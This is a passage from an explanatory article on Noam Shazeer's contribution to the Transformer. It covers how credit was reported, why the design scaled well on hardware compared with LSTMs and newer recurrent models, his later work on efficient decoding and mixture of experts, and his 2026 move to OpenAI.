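Shazeer's version probably got the project past its plateau. Uszkoreit's description of the model before Shazeer joined, Gomez's memory of a sprint afterwards and Jones's praise all support this, and none of the authors has publicly disputed it. There is much weaker evidence that Shazeer did it alone, or that the model was finished when he showed it to the others. Gomez recalls that the group was still finding out over the following weeks which parts the model needed.

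### What interviewers have added

Some of the praise for Shazeer comes from people who weren't there. Gilbert and Rosenthal told listeners that Levy's article was full of teammates saying things like "Noam is a magician" and "Noam is a wizard", and saying that he came back and said, "It works now." Only the "wizard" remark is something a teammate said about him. "Noam is a magician" turns Uszkoreit's general remark about magicians into one about Shazeer, and "It works now" is close to what Shazeer said about himself.

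They also compared his rewrite to the exploits of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had once cut the time Google's translation system needed for a sentence from 12 hours to a tenth of a second. According to the podcast, Dean did this by making the system handle words in parallel. Dean gave more detail in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a joint interview from February 2025. He said the old system made 100,000 disk look-ups for each word, and he spent two or three months with the translation team building a compressed version of the data that fitted in the memory of 200 machines and allowed look-ups in large batches. The podcast's account is broadly right but leaves out most of the engineering. It may well leave out similar detail about Shazeer's rewrite, for which no comparable first-hand description exists.

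The interviewer on that occasion, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced Shazeer as "the single person most responsible for the current AI revolution". Patel was welcoming a guest, and he had in mind mixture of experts and other work as well as the Transformer. The show notes for a 2023 podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, With Noam Shazeer*, are more restrained and credit him with "co-inventing Transformers at Google". The Batch states in its introduction that he "developed" multi-head self-attention, while the contribution note uses only the word "proposed". NVIDIA's report on the panel calls Vaswani the "lead author", although the paper listed its authors in random order.

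Later in the interview, Patel asked whether big ideas are inevitable. One of his two guests replied that this one had felt "in the air", and mentioned neural Turing machines, an earlier design in which a network uses attention to read from and write to a memory. But the guest added that "you need some group to go do it."

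## What did the paper change about scaling, and what did Shazeer do with it?

Shazeer explains the Transformer's success mainly in terms of hardware. He told The Batch that LSTMs had frustrated him, especially their computational problems, because "arithmetic is cheap and moving data is expensive on today's hardware."

### Why the design suited larger models

When a network multiplies one vector of 512 numbers by a 512 × 512 weight matrix, the chip must fetch 262,144 weights from memory and uses each one only once. Shazeer estimated that the chip spends 99% of its time fetching them. If the chip processes 50 vectors together, it fetches the weights once and uses each one 50 times.

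With an LSTM, the 50 vectors had to come from 50 different sentences, which left less memory for a larger model. With a Transformer, they can all come from one 50-token sentence during training.

Shazeer made this argument more generally in the February 2025 interview with Patel. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N³ multiplications but moves only about N² numbers, so with larger matrices the chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches. He thought deep learning as a whole had taken off roughly for this reason, and said it felt as if "the algorithms are following the hardware".

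The drawback is that self-attention compares every token with every other token. *Attention Is All You Need* has a table of formulas for the cost of each kind of layer, the number of consecutive steps, and the longest path between two positions. With vectors of 512 numbers, the formulas give:

| Layer | Operations, 50 tokens | Operations, 100,000 tokens | Consecutive steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
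| Self-attention | 1.3 million | 5.1 trillion | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | 13 million | 26 billion | Grows with length | Grows with length |
| Convolution over 3 tokens | 39 million | 79 billion | Constant | Grows with the logarithm of length |

A self-attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer at 50 tokens, but about 195 times as many at 100,000. These comparisons are rough because the formulas omit constant factors and the work of computing queries, keys and values. With those included, a self-attention layer needs about half as many multiplications as an LSTM layer at 50 tokens and about 49 times as many at 100,000.

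The team suggested that for very long texts each position could attend only to its neighbours. With a neighbourhood of 1,000 tokens, the 5.1 trillion operations would fall to 51 billion, but information would need about 100 layers to cross the text.

Making the model wider also reduces the share of computation spent comparing tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that these comparisons add a fraction n/12d to the rest of the computation, where n is the text length in tokens and d is the vector size. For the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with vectors of 1,600 numbers and a 1,024-token text, that fraction is about 5%. With 100,000 tokens, the comparisons would take about five times as much computation as everything else.

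### Do Transformers gain more from scale?

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that represent tokens and positions. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and found that each doubling of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The number of heads and layers made little difference if the total size stayed the same.

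They also trained LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where there was more preceding text to use. This fits the argument that recurrent networks have trouble linking distant words. But they compared models with equal numbers of parameters, so the result doesn't show how much compute a Transformer saves.

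Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the two designs by compute. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, and then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

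loss − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring that part down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested a Transformer with older components, including sinusoidal position encoding. Its exponent was 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed how fast the design improves with compute.

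They then extended the curves to much larger training runs. At 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that language models had become 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to Transformers, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 to the other changes they counted.

The factor of 352 is much less certain than the widening gap in small models. If the difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to a measured result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating "five orders of magnitude" beyond its experiments, and the revised version extrapolates about as far.

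The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its error signal reached back at most 32 tokens during training, while the Transformer learned from sequences of 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the LSTM's scaling, and they cite earlier studies in which changing the architecture barely changed the exponent.

### Did compute and data do most of the work?

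One objection is that Transformers improved so much mainly because companies spent far more on training them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or almost 5,000-fold in six years, which is far more than even their factor of 352 for the new design.

But the two are compatible. If Transformers gain more from each increase in compute, the same money spent on LSTMs would have bought less improvement, and the Transformer's advantage would have stayed modest without the extra spending.

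There is also a good case that better data drove much of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han combined model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They scored the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

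Their oldest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the result doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs. It suggests that refinements since GPT-2 have mattered less than data, at least for small models. Patel and Han add that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all. One example they give is mixture of experts, which Shazeer had worked on before the Transformer.

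Newer recurrent designs pose a stronger challenge to self-attention itself. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole text in parallel during training. The comparison covered 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformers when both used the same amount of compute, and this held across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to each other, so it can have more parameters for the same total compute.

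Several of the researchers, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, so they had an interest in this result. They compared xLSTM only with a standard Transformer and judged quality only by how well each model predicts text. Still, their runs were far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, and the results make it hard to argue that recurrence in any form must scale badly.

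Hybrid designs also keep some full attention, because a memory of fixed size can lose details from earlier in the text. Jamba, which AI21 released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven layers of Mamba, a recurrent design that also trains in parallel. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released in 2025, has one full attention layer for every three layers of a kind that needs less computation.

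These results suggest that the 2017 paper's most lasting contribution to scaling was showing that a network can learn language well while processing all positions in parallel. Full self-attention was the first method to do this convincingly at scale, but a good model may not need it in every layer.

### How OpenAI and Google took it up

OpenAI's research chief, Ilya Sutskever, knew members of the Transformer team from his time at Google. Soon after the paper came out, he suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea. Radford's work led to the first GPT model in 2018.

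According to Kaiser, around the time the paper was published, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that the company abandon its entire search index and train one huge Transformer network instead. Even Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous at the time.

The proposal was far ahead of the technology. The big translation model had about 213 million parameters, and nobody had shown that a network could store the contents of a search index and retrieve them reliably. But if Kaiser remembers correctly, Shazeer already saw the Transformer as more than a translation system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he doubts anyone at Google understood what the paper meant, which seems unfair, at least to Shazeer.

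In 2018 Google started using Transformers in its translation product and introduced BERT, a Transformer that learns from large amounts of text before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. Google began using BERT in search the following year. Shazeer told The Batch that reusing a trained model this way had been a pleasant surprise, because one expensive training run could cheaply serve many purposes.

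Uszkoreit later said that Google could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. In his view, the team saw the potential, but building such a model also required managers to commit a great deal of computing power and accept the risk of releasing it.

### Shazeer's papers after 2017

Much of Shazeer's later research dealt with the practical limits on larger Transformers, beginning with the length of text they could handle. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh et al., 2018), which lists Shazeer last of seven authors, removed the encoder and used only a decoder. It joined the source documents and the article into one long sequence, so the model could summarise by predicting the next token.

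The model wrote fluent paragraphs and whole Wikipedia articles. The team extended the input to 11,000 tokens by compressing the keys and values in some layers, whereas an ordinary decoder ran out of memory beyond about 4,000. Kaplan and colleagues cited this paper alongside OpenAI's first GPT paper when describing their own decoder-only models, so it was part of the work that led OpenAI to its scaling results.

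Memory was the next limit. In *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), Shazeer and colleagues presented a programming system for splitting one model's calculations across many chips. An engineer names the dimensions of each array and specifies which to split. The team trained Transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as the big model from the year before. They used as many as 512 processor cores and set a new record in English-French translation.

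In the same year, Shazeer and Mitchell Stern published Adafactor, a training method that stores less information about each parameter. Kaplan and colleagues used it for their models with more than a billion parameters, which would otherwise have run short of memory.

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), which Shazeer wrote alone, addresses a problem that parallel training had left unsolved. A Transformer still writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer. The chip moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic on it, which is the same problem he had complained about with LSTMs.

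In each layer of the base Transformer, every earlier token has a key and a value for each of the layer's eight heads, or 1,024 numbers. Shazeer's solution, multi-query attention, keeps eight separate queries but gives all the heads the same key and value, which leaves 128 numbers to fetch. In his translation test, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and the BLEU score fell only from 26.7 to 26.5.

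Later researchers looked for a compromise that would lose less quality. In grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, each small group of heads shares one key and value. With eight groups, their largest model averaged 47.1 across several tasks and ran more than five times as fast as the version with a separate key and value for every head, which averaged 47.2. Meta used the method in Llama 3. In 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead stored a compressed vector from which the model can reconstruct keys and values for each head.

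Shazeer also returned to mixture of experts. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), he and his Google colleagues William Fedus and Barret Zoph replaced the Transformer's feed-forward networks with sets of experts and sent each token to just one expert. His 2017 system had used several experts per token, on the assumption that the gating network needed to compare them to learn. Using one simplified the system and reduced communication between chips.

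Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, passing the trillion-parameter goal Shazeer and his co-authors had set in early 2017. In smaller tests, their method reached the same quality as an ordinary Transformer up to seven times as fast with the same computing resources. Gundlach and colleagues, using other studies, estimated the general saving from mixture of experts at only about a factor of two. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the sevenfold result was a best case against one model.

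His smaller suggestions also spread widely. In a short 2020 paper, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, he tested feed-forward networks in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. Gundlach and colleagues included one of these variants, SwiGLU, as a standard component of their modern Transformer.

### What he expected from scaling, and his move to OpenAI

Shazeer has long considered language modelling an ideal problem for large amounts of compute. The task is easy to define, the web supplies an enormous amount of training text, and he believes a system that predicts the next word well enough could do almost anything. He told The Batch that language is about 1,000 times as dense in information as images, so researchers can do more with the same compute.

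When The Batch asked where ever-larger models were leading, Shazeer pointed to OpenAI's papers, which had found no plateau in quality, and concluded, "So I don't see any end in sight." Kaplan and colleagues also saw no sign of the trend ending, but wrote that it must flatten out eventually because text is never perfectly predictable.

He supported his optimism with a cost estimate. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly a million dollars at 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation. Running it would cost about a millionth of a dollar per word, roughly a hundredth of what a reader pays per word for a paperback. The estimate of computing costs leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but it explains why he thought there was room for much larger models.

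Models have kept improving since then, though not only by getting larger. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

By February 2025 Shazeer's expectations had grown. In his introduction to the interview, Patel wrote that Shazeer "just bites every bullet", and listed a hundredfold increase in world GDP and a million automated researchers in Google's data centres. These summaries are Patel's and are much bolder than anything Shazeer told The Batch. In the interview, Shazeer also made a more practical argument, that chip and algorithm designers need to work together because neither group alone will choose less precise arithmetic, even when it makes a model much cheaper to run.

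At the time of that interview, Shazeer was one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. He had left Google in 2021 after it declined to push ahead with a chatbot that he and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had promoted, and the two founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it rights to use Character.AI's technology.

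He stayed less than two years. The Information (2026) reported on 17 June that OpenAI had told its staff he was joining. Quartz (2026) quoted his announcement, in which he called leaving Google "a difficult decision", and Altman's reply that hiring him "only took 10 years". Huxiu's Chinese news report *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) quoted a post by Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who welcomed him as head of architecture research and singled out his work on Transformers, mixture of experts and efficient decoding.
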